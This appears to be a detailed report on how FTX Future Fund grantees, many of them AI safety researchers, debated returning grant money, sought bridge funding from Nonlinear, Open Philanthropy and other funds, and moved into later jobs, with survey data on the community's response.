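Yudkowsky and Jason disagreed about money for work that a grantee had not yet done. Yudkowsky would have let people keep it if they still intended to do the work. Jason thought that someone who knows that money is stolen cannot make it theirs by starting to earn it now. Many stipends were more like a payment to an electricity company for a year of power in advance. If the company then learned that the money was stolen, it would be much less obvious that it should carry on supplying electricity and keep the rest than if it had already supplied the power.

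The freelance researcher faced this choice. Her original project was over, but before the collapse her regrantor had allowed her to use the remaining fifth of the money for anything reasonable. She could easily have done another project from her long list. She decided against it because FTX would have wanted to pay for almost any project she chose, so doing it would have rewarded the theft. She kept the other four-fifths because she, or the people she had hired, had earned it.

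Tax complicated the distinction between spent and unspent money. FTX had told her that she did not need to pay tax on the grants, which was unreliable advice because the United States taxes most grants to individuals as income, with an exception for some scholarships. She later considered this the clearest warning she had received that something was wrong with the foundation, and regretted having attributed it to the movement's usual disorganisation. Tax on 2022 income was generally due the following April, so a grantee who believed FTX could have spent the money before learning that they owed tax. She thought money owed in tax should count as spent even if the grantee had not yet paid it, because accepting the grant had created the debt. Miller worried that grantees who returned everything might still owe tax on it.

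### Whether good work justifies keeping the rest

Brad West, another commenter in sawyer's discussion, thought grantees should keep even unspent money unless the law required them to return it. He argued that a good project could do far more with $50,000 than the average FTX customer could, and that closing the project would harm the people it was meant to help. He did not think this reasoning excused fraud, because fraud makes it harder for people to trust each other. In his view, an innocent grantee who legally keeps the money does not damage trust in this way.

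Ruby replied that this was close to the reasoning that leads people to commit fraud. Jason asked who would bear the cost. He imagined a customer whose savings had fallen to $50,000, and asked whether the grantees who proposed to keep the rest had first reduced their own savings to that level. If not, he argued, they were forcing a stranger to make a donation they would not make themselves.

West's distinction between stealing money and keeping it is reasonable, but his argument would allow anyone with stolen money to keep it if they thought their plans were better than the owner's, and grantees were in a poor position to judge this about their own work. It would also remove one deterrent to stealing for a good cause, since a donor who wants to fund AI safety above all else might be less reluctant to steal if the money stays in AI safety after they are caught.

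The freelance researcher cared most about this last point. She compared a modern economy to a goose that lays golden eggs, and thought that every theft, however well meant, poisons it a little, so the reward for stealing should be as small as possible. If she could not repay the victims, she wanted the money to go to a cause that FTX had shown no interest in. Her second choice had been investigative journalism about cryptocurrency, but the one suitable journalist she found would not accept a large donation. She settled on Feeding America because FTX had not seemed to care much about poverty in the United States, and because she knew nobody at the charity who might benefit her in return.

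Her plan follows from her concern about incentives, but Jason's comparison with the car still counts against it, because someone who cannot reach the owner does not settle the matter by giving the car to a food bank. She could do little else, since the estate was the only route she knew to the victims and it did not answer. Some people also said the victims no longer needed the money, because the estate expected to pay their claims in full plus about 20%. She replied that the estate had valued those claims at November 2022 prices, and that bitcoin had since risen about sixfold.

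The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, returned a much larger sum. It had received $1.25 million and still had most of it. ARC concluded in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, regardless of the legal position. It set the full amount aside, and by 2024 it had returned the grant to the estate, less its legal and administrative costs. ARC considered its decision unusually easy because other donors were willing to fill the gap. It thought the question was harder for organisations that had spent the money and were less likely to be able to replace it.

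### When returning the money means hardship

Most individual grantees had fewer alternatives than ARC. Anthony Fleming, who did not mention his field, wrote in sawyer's discussion that he had no job and was using his FTX grant for rent and other expenses. He thought returning such money would in principle be very good if it reached the people who were owed it, but losing it would be a big problem for him.

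Pagw, a commenter on the resignation post, thought people living on grants should be able to keep doing so until they found other income. Yudkowsky thought people who could no longer do the work could keep enough to cover about a month's job search. The freelance researcher agreed that nobody should ruin their life to return money. Returning hers was easy because she had savings, and she thought she deserved more credit for the earlier decisions that had made it easy than for giving the money back.

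A commenter on her post gave a reason to treat individuals more generously than charities. If a fraudster gives a cancer charity $500,000 and the charity spends it on research, the charity has done what it exists to do and is hardly worse off than before. An individual who spends a year on a project gives up the money they could have earned elsewhere. The commenter thought the cost of moving home after a grant collapsed might count in the same way.

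Hardship is a weaker reason to keep the money than having earned it, because some of FTX's customers were in hardship too. It also ends when the grantee finds a job, so it justifies repaying late more easily than never repaying. But Miller estimated that grantees could return perhaps a thousandth of what customers had lost. Spread among all the customers, $10,000 would be worth almost nothing to each, while it might cover several months of Fleming's rent.

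MichaelStJules, another commenter, suggested that the movement's large donors should repay customers on grantees' behalf, so that no one would lose their home. The donors could take the money from their budgets for the causes FTX had favoured, which would keep those causes from profiting from the fraud. Jason thought the roughly $200 million the fund had reportedly given away would probably be enough to offer significant compensation to smaller depositors who could show financial hardship.

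In November 2022, Fleming still had to decide whether to spend his grant on rent. If he spent it and the estate later won a claim against him, he would owe money he no longer had. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel faced a similar decision because her husband had received a grant before the last 90 days. They stopped committing any more of it, which she acknowledged was easy for them because it made very little difference to their finances.

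## Finding money for the next few months

Fleming, like a grantee whose money had never arrived, needed rent for the winter from some source other than FTX. Bridge funding is short-term money that covers living or project costs until someone finds longer-term funding. *FTX-collapse-related resources*, a list on the effective altruism forum, dates CEA's offer of someone to talk to to 10 November, the first offer of emergency money to 13 November, and Open Philanthropy's call for applications to 16 November, five days after the bankruptcy filing.

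Applicants could easily find schemes to apply to, but it was harder to find one that suited them. Fast funding came in small amounts, while larger amounts took weeks and depended on how good a funder thought the applicant's work was.

### Emergency grants of under $10,000

Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports projects on AI risk, made the first offer. It invited Future Fund grantees to apply if less than $10,000 would help them substantially. For someone living on $50,000 a year, $10,000 would last about ten weeks. The form took under ten minutes, and Nonlinear promised to reply as soon as it could. It took the idea from Fast Grants, which had funded Covid research very quickly in 2020.

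An intern at Nonlinear later said that about 40 people had applied so far and that, as far as he knew, Nonlinear had approved about 10 of the most urgent requests. About eight applicants had said they needed an answer within a week, one of them in less than three days. He believed the emergency grants came with no conditions.

Ten out of 40 was an interim figure, since Nonlinear was taking the urgent cases first and may have paid others later. The ten or so grants the intern knew of would have totaled less than $100,000. Nonlinear has since closed the fund and now refers people to Open Philanthropy and other funders, but it does not appear to have published final figures.

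Nonlinear said the money came from its operating budget and private donors, and that it would not use any of its own Future Fund grant, which a commenter put at $250,000. Some readers still asked whether the FTX estate might pursue Nonlinear and then the people it had helped. Nonlinear had spoken to lawyers and distressed-debt investors, and was not very worried about very small grants. The estate was later reluctant to pursue the smallest donations, which suggests Nonlinear was right. Applicants also had to weigh commenters' concerns about how Nonlinear treated its staff, which Nonlinear disputed, against how soon they needed the money.

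### Open Philanthropy's call for affected grantees

People with larger losses could apply to Open Philanthropy, whose 2022 call, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, gave no maximum. The call was open to people working on biosecurity, AI risk or building the "longtermist" community, which prioritizes humanity's long-term future. They could apply if the Future Fund had not paid everything it had committed, they wanted to set aside its money for FTX's creditors or depositors, or the collapse had affected their funding in some other way.

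One forum user asked whether people with enough money for the time being should leave the scheme to those in urgent need. A staff member replied that anyone affected could apply if their work was in one of the focus areas. This allowed people whose grants would have paid for the following year to seek replacement funding before they ran short.

Open Philanthropy said it would judge applications from people who had lost FTX funding by the same standard as others, while giving some weight to stability and continuity, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them. It had not decided how to treat requests from people who wanted to set their FTX money aside, and asked them not to assume that it would fund them.

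By 13 November Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had announced that it was pausing most new longtermist funding. Its assets had fallen over the past year, and the Future Fund's grantees now needed money too, so it expected to set a stricter standard and fund a smaller share of requests. Karnofsky made an exception for some time-sensitive requests, especially small ones, that seemed highly likely to meet the new standard. This suited individuals, who mostly needed small sums soon, but only if a grant-maker could tell quickly that their work was good enough.

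Commenters disagreed about how many of the Future Fund's grantees Open Philanthropy should take on. One argued that the Future Fund had already put a lot of thought into choosing them, and suggested asking its former staff which grants they were most enthusiastic about. Another replied that FTX's support did not make a project worth funding, and that funding weak projects for another year or more would waste money. This commenter preferred exit grants of about three months to help people move to other work.

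An advantage of exit grants for individuals is that a funder doesn't have to believe in someone's project to pay their rent while they look for work. These grants are less useful to someone with a good project who wanted to continue it.

### Why there was no guarantee against clawbacks

One forum user asked Open Philanthropy to consider covering clawbacks for some or all grantees. The user thought this might be fairly cheap, since the estate might never pursue most clawbacks, and would spare many people stress and unnecessary caution. Someone in Fleming's position could then have spent his grant on rent without risking a debt.

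Another commenter doubted that it would be cheap, because insurance can make a lawsuit more likely. You probably wouldn't sue an uninsured philosophy student who negligently broke your leg, because the student has no money, but you might if the student were insured. Similarly, the estate had little reason to spend lawyers' time on a researcher with $20,000 and no savings, but it would have had more if it knew that a foundation with billions of dollars would pay.

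The commenter still thought some form of insurance could cost less than replacing all of grantees' FTX money, which treats the loss as certain. If grantees felt morally obliged to return a grant, a funder might match whatever they returned from their own pockets. Contributing their own money would give them a reason not to be too generous with the funder's money.

Open Philanthropy replied that it did not expect to offer a guarantee. It later said that it was still working out the details and that anyone worried about clawbacks should apply anyway.

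### What applicants had to show

Open Philanthropy's *Application form for grantees impacted by recent events* was short because its main purpose was to sort requests by urgency. Applicants attached a CV of no more than two pages and explained how the collapse had affected them. They said by what dates they needed a decision and the money, and why. They also listed other funders they had tried or planned to try, and described what would happen without the grant, including any financial hardship.

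One user was preparing to rewrite an old proposal when another applicant told them that the instructions on the form were to write nothing new and attach only what had already been sent to the Future Fund. This saved time for people who had applied through the open call and had a full proposal on file. A regrantor's candidate may have had much less to attach, since the regrantor had made the case for them.

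Open Philanthropy wanted one representative to apply for a whole organisation or fellowship, so people in a group programme could not apply for themselves. This avoided dozens of overlapping requests, but people such as the grantee whose housing came from a programme had to rely on its organisers to apply and make a good case.

### How long an answer took

Open Philanthropy gave priority to applicants who were short of time and whose work seemed highly likely to meet its new standard. When it was unsure about an applicant, it aimed to reply by the deadline they had given, or within six weeks if they were not in a hurry. It warned that replies might take longer while it decided what the standard should be.

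Six weeks after the call was 28 December. Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, which Karnofsky posted on 30 January 2023, says the pause ended about a month before the post, so at roughly the same time. A borderline applicant from November could therefore easily have waited until the new year.

To set the new standard, staff had ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-associated funders. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grantmaking would clearly have met the standard, and another 30% would have met it on certain conditions, such as not taking too much staff time to investigate. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would have qualified was 55%.

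These percentages are shares of dollars, most of which went to large organisations. A commenter who tried to reconstruct the list from public records counted 142 grants worth about $235 million, with the ten largest accounting for more than half the total. Someone with a $30,000 stipend could learn very little about their own chances from the percentages. Another commenter asked whether the higher standard affected individuals and organisations equally, but apparently got no public answer.

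### What the call paid individuals

Open Philanthropy has published one total for individuals from this programme, $753,162 for career transition plans, but not the number of recipients. If the average grant was about $17,000, as it was for the Future Fund's grants under $50,000, the money would have reached about 44 people. At $50,000 each, it would have reached 15. The true number could be outside this range, but if several hundred people had shared the money, each would have received little.

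The total may also leave out some individuals, because it covers only grants to help people change careers. Open Philanthropy listed many of the programme's other grants elsewhere, and those might include grants to researchers continuing the same project. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the number of applicants either, so outsiders cannot work out what share it funded. Five months after the call, a forum user asked how many grants the programme had made, if any, but the thread has no reply.

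The accounts do not show how much went to AI safety either. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, which Coefficient Giving published when it was still called Open Philanthropy, lists the programme under building the effective altruism community. That category would include transition grants to both AI safety and biosecurity researchers.

### Funds that were already open

People could also apply to funds that existed before the collapse. The Long-Term Future Fund was the most obvious one for an independent AI safety researcher. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers its grants from January 2022 to April 2023. The fund gave money to 37% of all applicants, or half if those rejected without a full review are excluded. The average grant was about $37,000, enough to do much more than cover a gap of a few months.

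The fund's median response time was 29 days, which is fast for a grant-maker but slow for someone whose rent is due in a week. Applications also rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022. Based on its own ratings, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year under the new standard.

Applying to both this fund and Open Philanthropy gave people less of a second chance than it seemed to, because both depended heavily on the same donors. Bergal and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's 2022 money at about 45%. Different people judged the applications, though, so someone rejected by one could still get a grant from the other.

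The EA Infrastructure Fund, which had supported Magnuson, mainly funded work that helps the effective altruism movement. The fund's *June 2023* (2023) reports that it recommended 264 of the 518 applications it fully considered in 2022, for an average of about $43,000, though most of that year came before the collapse. In December, *The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have paused its grantmaking* (2022) passed on reports that the fund had stopped making grants and was holding back payments it had already approved. If so, people who had turned to it after losing an FTX grant might again be approved but not paid. The reports were second-hand, and the writer had found no official explanation. One person who had applied a week earlier said they particularly needed to know before the end of the year whether they would get the money.

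### Small donors and savings

Many people with modest sums to give wanted to help but had few ways to do so. *Crowdfunding to Rescue FTX Grants* (2022) suggested a public appeal to replace the promised money, and a reply directed readers to Open Philanthropy's call. But Open Philanthropy was only answering people who might give more than $250,000. This limit was reasonable because its staff were already busy with applications, but it left smaller donors to make their own arrangements.

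Chris Leong announced the *AI Safety Microgrant Round* (2022) on 14 November, with money from himself, Damola Morenikeji and David Kristoffersson. They had $6,000 in total and offered grants of up to $2,000 for small projects that would bring people into AI safety. Applicants had until 1 December to fill in a form that took less than 15 minutes, and shortlisted applicants could expect a call within two weeks of the deadline.

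The three donors described the round as a proof of concept and did not repeat it. They never meant it to pay anyone's rent. They avoided most technical research because they thought it would be too hard to judge. They were also reluctant to give $2,000 to a project that needed another $6,000 from someone else, and many people who had lost a larger grant were in that position. But a small sum could pay for something specific. One donor had previously given $200 towards ten maths lessons, and the recipient used the results to win another grant.

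Savings required no application and probably paid a large part of the bills that winter. Not everyone had as much saved as the freelance researcher. People whose families could give them a room or a loan had more time to wait for a funder's decision, but nobody appears to have counted how many had such help.

### People the schemes did not fit

The table compares what an applicant could expect from each source.

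| Source of money | Main purpose | Size of grants | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Future Fund grantees in financial crisis | Under $10,000 | Some urgent cases within days |
| *AI Safety Microgrant Round* | Small projects to bring people into AI safety | Up to $2,000 | About a month from the announcement |
| Open Philanthropy | Affected grantees in its focus areas | No stated maximum | Six weeks or by the applicant's deadline, if possible |
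| Long-Term Future Fund | Work on the long-term future, including AI safety | About $37,000 on average | Median of 29 days |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | Work that supports effective altruism | About $43,000 on average in 2022 | Uncertain in December 2022 |

People with only a regrantor's promise were in a weak position. If the Future Fund had never approved their grant, they could not truthfully choose the first option on Open Philanthropy's form, which was for people the fund had awarded a grant. They could choose the option for people affected in some other way. Open Philanthropy meant this category to be broad, and gave the example of someone who had expected money from a grantee that planned to pass some on. But they had to explain, without an award letter, a grant that might exist only in a conversation or a few messages.

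Other grantees worked outside the three areas in Open Philanthropy's call, because the Future Fund had supported a wider range of work. Applicants could select economic growth, forecasting or space governance on the form, but this did not mean that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund work in those areas. With applicants' permission, it might send their applications to another funder, though it expected to do so in only a few cases. It had contacted some grantees in global health and animal welfare itself, and allowed others to use the same form. Grantees in unrelated academic fields had less chance of funding, and Kettnaker, whose subject was the philosophy of computer science, found no replacement before his college's deadline.

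Deadlines were another problem. Nonlinear could help someone who needed $3,000 within days, but someone who needed $25,000 that quickly had almost no options. Open Philanthropy tried to answer urgent requests in time, but it handled the clearest cases first, so someone with urgent bills and a borderline project could still wait a long time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had a fellowship that could pay for five years of study for PhD students in AI safety, but applications were due on 15 November, four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

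Some people needed a job more than another grant. High Impact Professionals, an organisation that helps people find socially useful work, offered to pass their details to employers in *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees* (2022). Five months later, it did not know how many people had found work this way, because it had not collected that information. Rational Animations, which makes educational videos, replied to the offer that it might hire contractors, including scriptwriters and illustrators. It warned that anyone who needed a job quickly should not wait for its answer, and said its own funding would last until about March.

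## Where people worked next

A grantee who got three months of bridge funding in December 2022 needed a longer-term source of income by March 2023. They could look for another funder and stay independent, or apply for a job at a university, a nonprofit or a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind). Some people would have to leave the field.

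### Staying independent

*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a guide from before the collapse, describes an attractive life. Its author was 29, expected to earn about $90,000 that year and chose their own research questions. Each grant application took about a day to write, and funders usually answered in about a month. The guide adds that independence meant self-employment "and everything that goes with it".

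In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious place to send such an application. According to Bergal and colleagues, it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, or about 20 grants a month. In its first four months, the Future Fund had made about 30 grants a month, counting only those under $50,000. At 20 grants a month, the Long-Term Future Fund could not have taken on everyone the Future Fund had been supporting, even if it had turned away all its other applicants.

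The fund's grants to individuals varied widely in size. In June 2022 Thomas Kehrenberg got $15,000 for six months of alignment research, and Gergely Szucs got $70,000 for the same length of time. In July 2023 the fund awarded Arthur Conmy $52,000 for six months of work on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Conmy had already co-written a paper that impressed the fund.

Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, usually started from what a person could earn in industry and took off 30%. He also thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more, because they pay for health insurance, payroll taxes and other costs that employers often cover. Under both rules, someone who could earn $200,000 in industry would get a stipend of $168,000 to $196,000, though much of the 20–40% increase would go on those costs.

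After the collapse, Habryka was no longer sure about these rules. He wondered whether the fund should pay much less and accept losing some talented people, so that the field could cope better with sudden losses of funding.

Applicants in mid-2023 had worse odds than those of the previous year. The fund's higher standard alone would have cut the success rate for fully reviewed applications from 50% to about 36%. The fund had also put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that still met the standard, so it would pay for only about 22% of fully reviewed applications without delay. This rough estimate assumes that applicants in 2023 were as strong as those in 2022. One person who applied at the end of April emailed twice over the next four months and got no reply.

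On 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,870 in reserve and was spending about $1 million a month. Open Philanthropy had agreed to add $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million. If small donors gave enough to claim the full match, the donations and match together would bring in $5.25 million, or about five months of grants. The fund had also approved a $220,000 stipend for Alexander Turner, whom it had supported since 2020, but had not yet paid him. Many Future Fund grantees had been at the same stage when FTX failed, but Turner's funder was only short of money and did not announce its closure until August 2026.

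### Working for a lab, a university or a nonprofit

A frontier lab could offer most of what an independent researcher lacked, including a salary, visa sponsorship, experienced colleagues, large amounts of computing power and access to unreleased models. But the company had the final say over what its researchers worked on and published. Some safety researchers refused to join a lab because they thought they would be helping it build dangerous systems sooner. Applicants could spend months in interviews and still be turned down.

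Neel Nanda worked on interpretability at Anthropic before going independent, and by early 2023 he was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team, according to Filan (2023), who interviewed him for a podcast. While independent, he also produced materials to help other people enter the field. Open Philanthropy supported his independent work with a $70,000 grant, and he is not known to have lost any FTX money.

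The disadvantage of working outside a lab depended on the research. Joseph Bloom, who got $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, had studied a model that chose actions in a simple simulated environment, and he didn't need a lab's unreleased systems for that work. Researchers who wanted to study how the newest models behaved before release needed a lab's cooperation.

Universities usually gave people more freedom than labs did, and they committed money for longer than most grant-makers. A doctoral student might have funding for three to five years. American universities could also hire foreign researchers without entering the annual lottery for H-1B work visas, as most companies had to. But doctoral stipends were low, and few university groups could afford to train large models.

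The academic calendar was a bigger problem for someone who had just lost a grant. Many American doctoral programmes take applications in December for the following autumn, so a grantee who applied straight away still needed about nine months' income. The Long-Term Future Fund helped some people who were already students. In 2022 it gave Francis Rhys Ward $6,350 towards a PhD in AI safety at Imperial College London, and Ondrej Bajgar $11,579 to cover two years of a PhD in AI safety at Oxford.

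Another option was a staff job at a university. Evan R. Murphy describes himself in an undated forum profile as a former Google software engineer doing independent alignment research. By February 2025, according to a second profile, he was a technical researcher at the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley. He does not explain the move in either profile.

Nonprofits could offer an employment contract and colleagues with similar goals, though usually for less pay than a lab. Some relied on the same donors as independent researchers. Thomas Larsen, who assessed Bloom's application for the Long-Term Future Fund, named Ought as one place where Bloom might find a job, but Ought had been due $5 million from the Future Fund. An employee there still had more protection than someone living on a stipend, because an organisation with savings or other donors can keep paying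 staff for a while.

Researchers could work independently with some support from a nonprofit. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, received half her stipend for two years from a $100,000 Long-Term Future Fund grant and the other half from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Others started their own organisations. Jessica Rumbelow received $195,000 to found Leap Laboratories, which planned to build interpretability tools for many kinds of model.

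Rumbelow had come through MATS, a programme in Berkeley that pairs junior alignment researchers with experienced mentors. It was one of the faster ways into the field for people who could not yet get a job in it. Jay Bailey received $79,120 from the Long-Term Future Fund in June 2022 to work on machine learning for AI safety, and about five months later he had an invitation to spend two months at MATS. This was a training place, so he would still need a job or another grant afterwards.

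### Leaving the field

An ordinary software job might have been a programmer's quickest way back to a steady income, but it was a bad time to look for one. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs two days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Researchers in philosophy or theoretical alignment had fewer employers to approach, and people who had moved abroad might not have been allowed to take a job where they lived.

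Open Philanthropy's career transition grants suggest that several people changed the kind of work they did, but Open Philanthropy did not publish where they went. A recipient could have used such a grant to move to another part of AI safety or to leave the field.

### What became of named grantees

The Future Fund announced grants to several AI safety researchers whose later jobs are public. One of them is Thomas Kwa, whose grant was for three months of research. Kwa writes in his profile on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, that he worked at MIRI, then METR, then OpenAI. Before joining METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, he did interpretability research through MATS, according to METR's staff page. An older profile by Kwa lists the same moves up to METR.

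He posted research published by METR in July 2026 and was at OpenAI by early September. So at least one person on the Future Fund's list joined a frontier lab, but he did so more than three and a half years after the collapse and had other jobs in between. He does not give FTX as a reason for any of his moves.

The Future Fund awarded Aaron Scher $28,500 for a summer of alignment research in Berkeley. The grant was probably for the summer of 2022, in which case he had probably received and spent the money by the time FTX failed. According to his MIRI staff page, he finished a psychology degree in 2022 and spent about a year learning about the field and helping it grow. He began independent research with MATS in the summer of 2023, later managed four student research teams, and joined MIRI's technical governance team in July 2024.

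Gabriel Recchia's later funding looks more like a replacement grant. The Future Fund listed $380,000 for him to train language models at Cambridge to find flaws in other models' arguments, and test whether this helped non-experts judge those arguments. Open Philanthropy later recommended $408,255 over two years for Modulo Research, where Recchia leads work on "sandwiching". In these experiments, non-experts use a model to attempt a task too hard for them, and researchers compare their answers with those of experts.

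The two projects cover similar questions and cost about the same. But Open Philanthropy did not describe its grant as a replacement, and researchers often get a second grant for related work after the first has been paid out.

The table lists these three people, the two named grantees who have publicly described losing Future Fund money, and Nanda for comparison.

| Person and field | Work before | Grant stage in November 2022 | Later work | Blames FTX? | Source |
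|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbinian Kettnaker, philosophy of computer science | First term of a Cambridge PhD | Approved but unpaid | Left in February 2023; place still on hold that April | Yes | Howcroft |
| Markus Amalthea Magnuson, technical support for nonprofits | Ran the Altruistic Agency | Final checks unfinished | Raising money again in November 2022; work a year later unknown | Yes, for losing his 2023 funding | His own forum posts |
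| Thomas Kwa, AI safety | Studied computer science at Caltech | Announced; payment unconfirmed | MIRI, MATS and METR, on unknown dates; OpenAI by September 2026 | No cause given | Kwa; METR |
| Aaron Scher, AI safety | Psychology degree, finished in 2022 | Announced; probably complete | MATS in summer 2023, then managed student research teams; MIRI from July 2024 | No cause given | MIRI |
| Gabriel Recchia, AI safety | Research at Cambridge | Announced; payment unconfirmed | Led research at Modulo, on unknown dates | No cause given | Open Philanthropy |
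| Neel Nanda, AI safety (comparison) | Independent research, after Anthropic | No known Future Fund grant | DeepMind from about February 2023 | Not applicable | Filan |

No Future Fund grantee appears to have published an account saying that the collapse pushed them into a frontier lab. Kettnaker is the only named grantee known to have said publicly that he left a post or a course because of FTX, and he was not an AI safety researcher.

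People who stayed in AI safety are also much easier to trace than people who left. Kwa and Scher have staff pages because organisations in the field hired them. Someone who went back to an ordinary software job in 2023 would have had no reason to mention a cancelled alignment grant on their new employer's website. The table is therefore poor evidence of how many people left.

### Why the dates prove little

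OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Over the next few months AI drew intense public interest, and the labs were hiring. A grantee who joined one in the spring of 2023 might have done so because they had lost their stipend, because they had a much better offer than they could have got a year earlier, or both. Nanda moved from independent research to DeepMind during this period without, as far as anyone knows, losing a Future Fund grant.

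Many of the grants were also about to end. Kwa's was for three months, and David Xu, another AI safety researcher on the list, had $50,000 for six months. The fund had announced both by the summer of 2022, so even if the work started late, both men would probably have needed new income by early 2023. Without the collapse, some grantees would have had their grants renewed and others would have taken jobs, and nobody can tell from a CV which would have happened to a given person.

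The growing number of applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund is not good evidence of displaced grantees either. The monthly average for 2022 was almost double that of late 2021, and for most of 2022 the public still believed FTX was solvent. The further rise in early 2023 could include people who had lost FTX funding, but it also came just after ChatGPT made many more people worry about AI.

A convincing study would compare two groups of AI safety researchers at similar points in their careers, all approved by the Future Fund for similar sums in the autumn of 2022. One group would have received their money shortly before the freeze, and the other would still have been waiting. If the order of payment was mostly administrative luck, a difference in where the two groups were working a year later would mostly reflect the loss of the grant.

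Such a study would need a private list of approvals and payment dates. It might still understate the effect, because some people in the first group stopped spending their money for fear of a clawback and some in the second found a new funder within weeks, which would make the two groups look more alike.

There might also be too few people to study. If each group had 40 people and about 30% of them had moved to a lab, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 20 percentage points, so the study could easily miss a real difference of ten points. By June 2022 the Future Fund had made only 76 grants for AI, including those to organisations, so there might not even be 40 people for each group.

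This comparison would also leave out researchers who had never applied to the Future Fund, even though the collapse made money scarcer for them too. To measure that wider effect, someone would have to compare AI safety researchers with machine learning researchers who had similar skills but did not depend on these donors, before and after November 2022. Both groups lived through the ChatGPT boom, so the boom would distort the result less, though the labs may have wanted one group more than the other.

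### Whether independence was worth keeping

Larsen recommended Bloom's $50,000 grant but also encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs, because he thought people generally got more done in an organisation than on their own. The jobs were so competitive that he expected Bloom not to get one, in which case he thought it was "great to pay him to do independent alignment research". Bloom later received more funding, and Anthropic mentioned his work in one of its updates.

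Habryka's support for Turner is a better argument that independence is valuable in itself. Habryka strongly disagreed with the directions Turner had chosen for most of his career, yet thought the grants to him were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner did high-quality work and had produced more insight than Habryka expected, given that Habryka thought the approach would be fruitless. A manager with the same doubts might have told Turner to work on something else. If nobody knows which approach to alignment will succeed, the field benefits from having some researchers who can pursue approaches that others doubt.

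A grant-maker may struggle to tell whether someone working alone is making progress. Habryka had not engaged much with Kosoy's research, which is highly technical, so he relied largely on references and on what she had written in other discussions. He also worried that generous stipends would attract people who wanted to avoid supervision. When donors asked in 2023 what had become of the people the fund had paid to learn the field, it had no public data to give them. Its managers, who were judging their own decisions, thought these grants were often useful.

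Working alone is also hard on people who are new to research, because they have no one to tell them that an idea has already failed. By 2025 MATS was offering something between independent work and a job. Its summer 2025 programme gave people ten weeks with a mentor, a stipend, housing, an office and computing resources, and some could stay on for another six to twelve months. But MATS has accepted only about 15% of applicants, and it has turned away experienced researchers who had no better option.

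Kwa and Scher both went through MATS and now work for organisations. Two people are not much evidence, but their careers fit Larsen's view better than the idea of independent research as a job for life. A year on a grant can give someone the papers and references to get hired, and the insecurity is easier to accept for a year or two than for a decade. The argument is weaker for someone like Turner, who already had a research record and a direction he wanted to pursue.

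People could still get grants for independent work in 2026, at least small ones. Nanda, who now leads DeepMind's interpretability team, also makes grants through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. His Manifund page, *Neel Nanda*, lists grants of $5,400 for interpretability research in the spring of 2026 and $15,000 for research from February to June. The larger grant comes to $3,000 a month, about a third of what Conmy received in 2023, so a researcher would struggle to live on it alone in Berkeley or London.

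## Who was hit hardest, and what the surveys can show

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs a regular survey of the effective altruism community, and its 2022 round was already open when FTX failed. In December it worked with CEA to add a section on the crisis. Its *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people, of whom 1,012 answered the section as part of the main survey and 300 through a separate link for people who had already finished it. According to the forum version, about 80% of those invited to answer the section agreed. Before the crisis, 83% had agreed to answer a different set of optional questions, so the subject does not seem to have put many people off.

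Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community and answered questions about trust, mental health and any concerns the crisis had raised for them. The published results contain nothing about lost grants or income, and they do not separate grantees from other respondents. They compare people by gender, race, age, involvement in the movement and the causes they favoured. Rethink Priorities also could not have identified AI safety researchers by occupation, because the survey did not ask people to describe their careers that year (Sleegers and Moss, 2023, *EA Survey 2022*).

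The survey measures attitudes, and its closest measure of hardship is the answers about mental health. Some 13% of respondents agreed that the crisis had substantially harmed their mental health in the short term, and 4% expected long-term harm. If everyone answered, that is about 170 and 50 people. Short-term harm was more common among those most involved in the movement and those who favoured longtermist causes. Most Future Fund grantees probably belonged to both groups, so lost grants may explain some of the difference. But people in these groups also had more friends in the movement and identified more strongly with it, so they could have been badly shaken without losing any money.

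Attitudes are a poor guide to harm, since a grantee could easily have approved of CEA's response and still been unable to pay January's rent. Respondents who favoured longtermist causes were less worried than others about the movement's organisations and leaders, and more likely to think the movement had responded well, but they were also more likely to say the crisis had harmed their mental health.

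### A small average and some large losses

On a ten-point scale, respondents' average satisfaction was 0.54 points lower than they remembered it being at the start of November, and the median fell from 8 to 7. Trust fell more visibly, with 31% of respondents saying they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, not counting those who worked at FTX and Alameda.

Ben West, then CEA's interim managing director, combined these results with surveys of students and the general public in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA* (2023). He concluded that the crash "hasn't, overall, impacted sentiments toward EA very much", but acknowledged that it had seriously affected some people's mental health and trust. Several commenters thought he was playing down the results from the community itself. One pointed out that members of a group rarely rate it below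 about 7, because people who dislike it leave, so half a point is a large part of the range that members use.

Another commenter looked at the 951 people who had given both a "before" and an "after" rating. Of these, 53% gave the same rating for both, 43% gave a lower "after" rating, and 4% gave a higher one. Among those whose rating fell, two-thirds lowered it by one point, and about 11%, or roughly 45 people, lowered it by three points or more.

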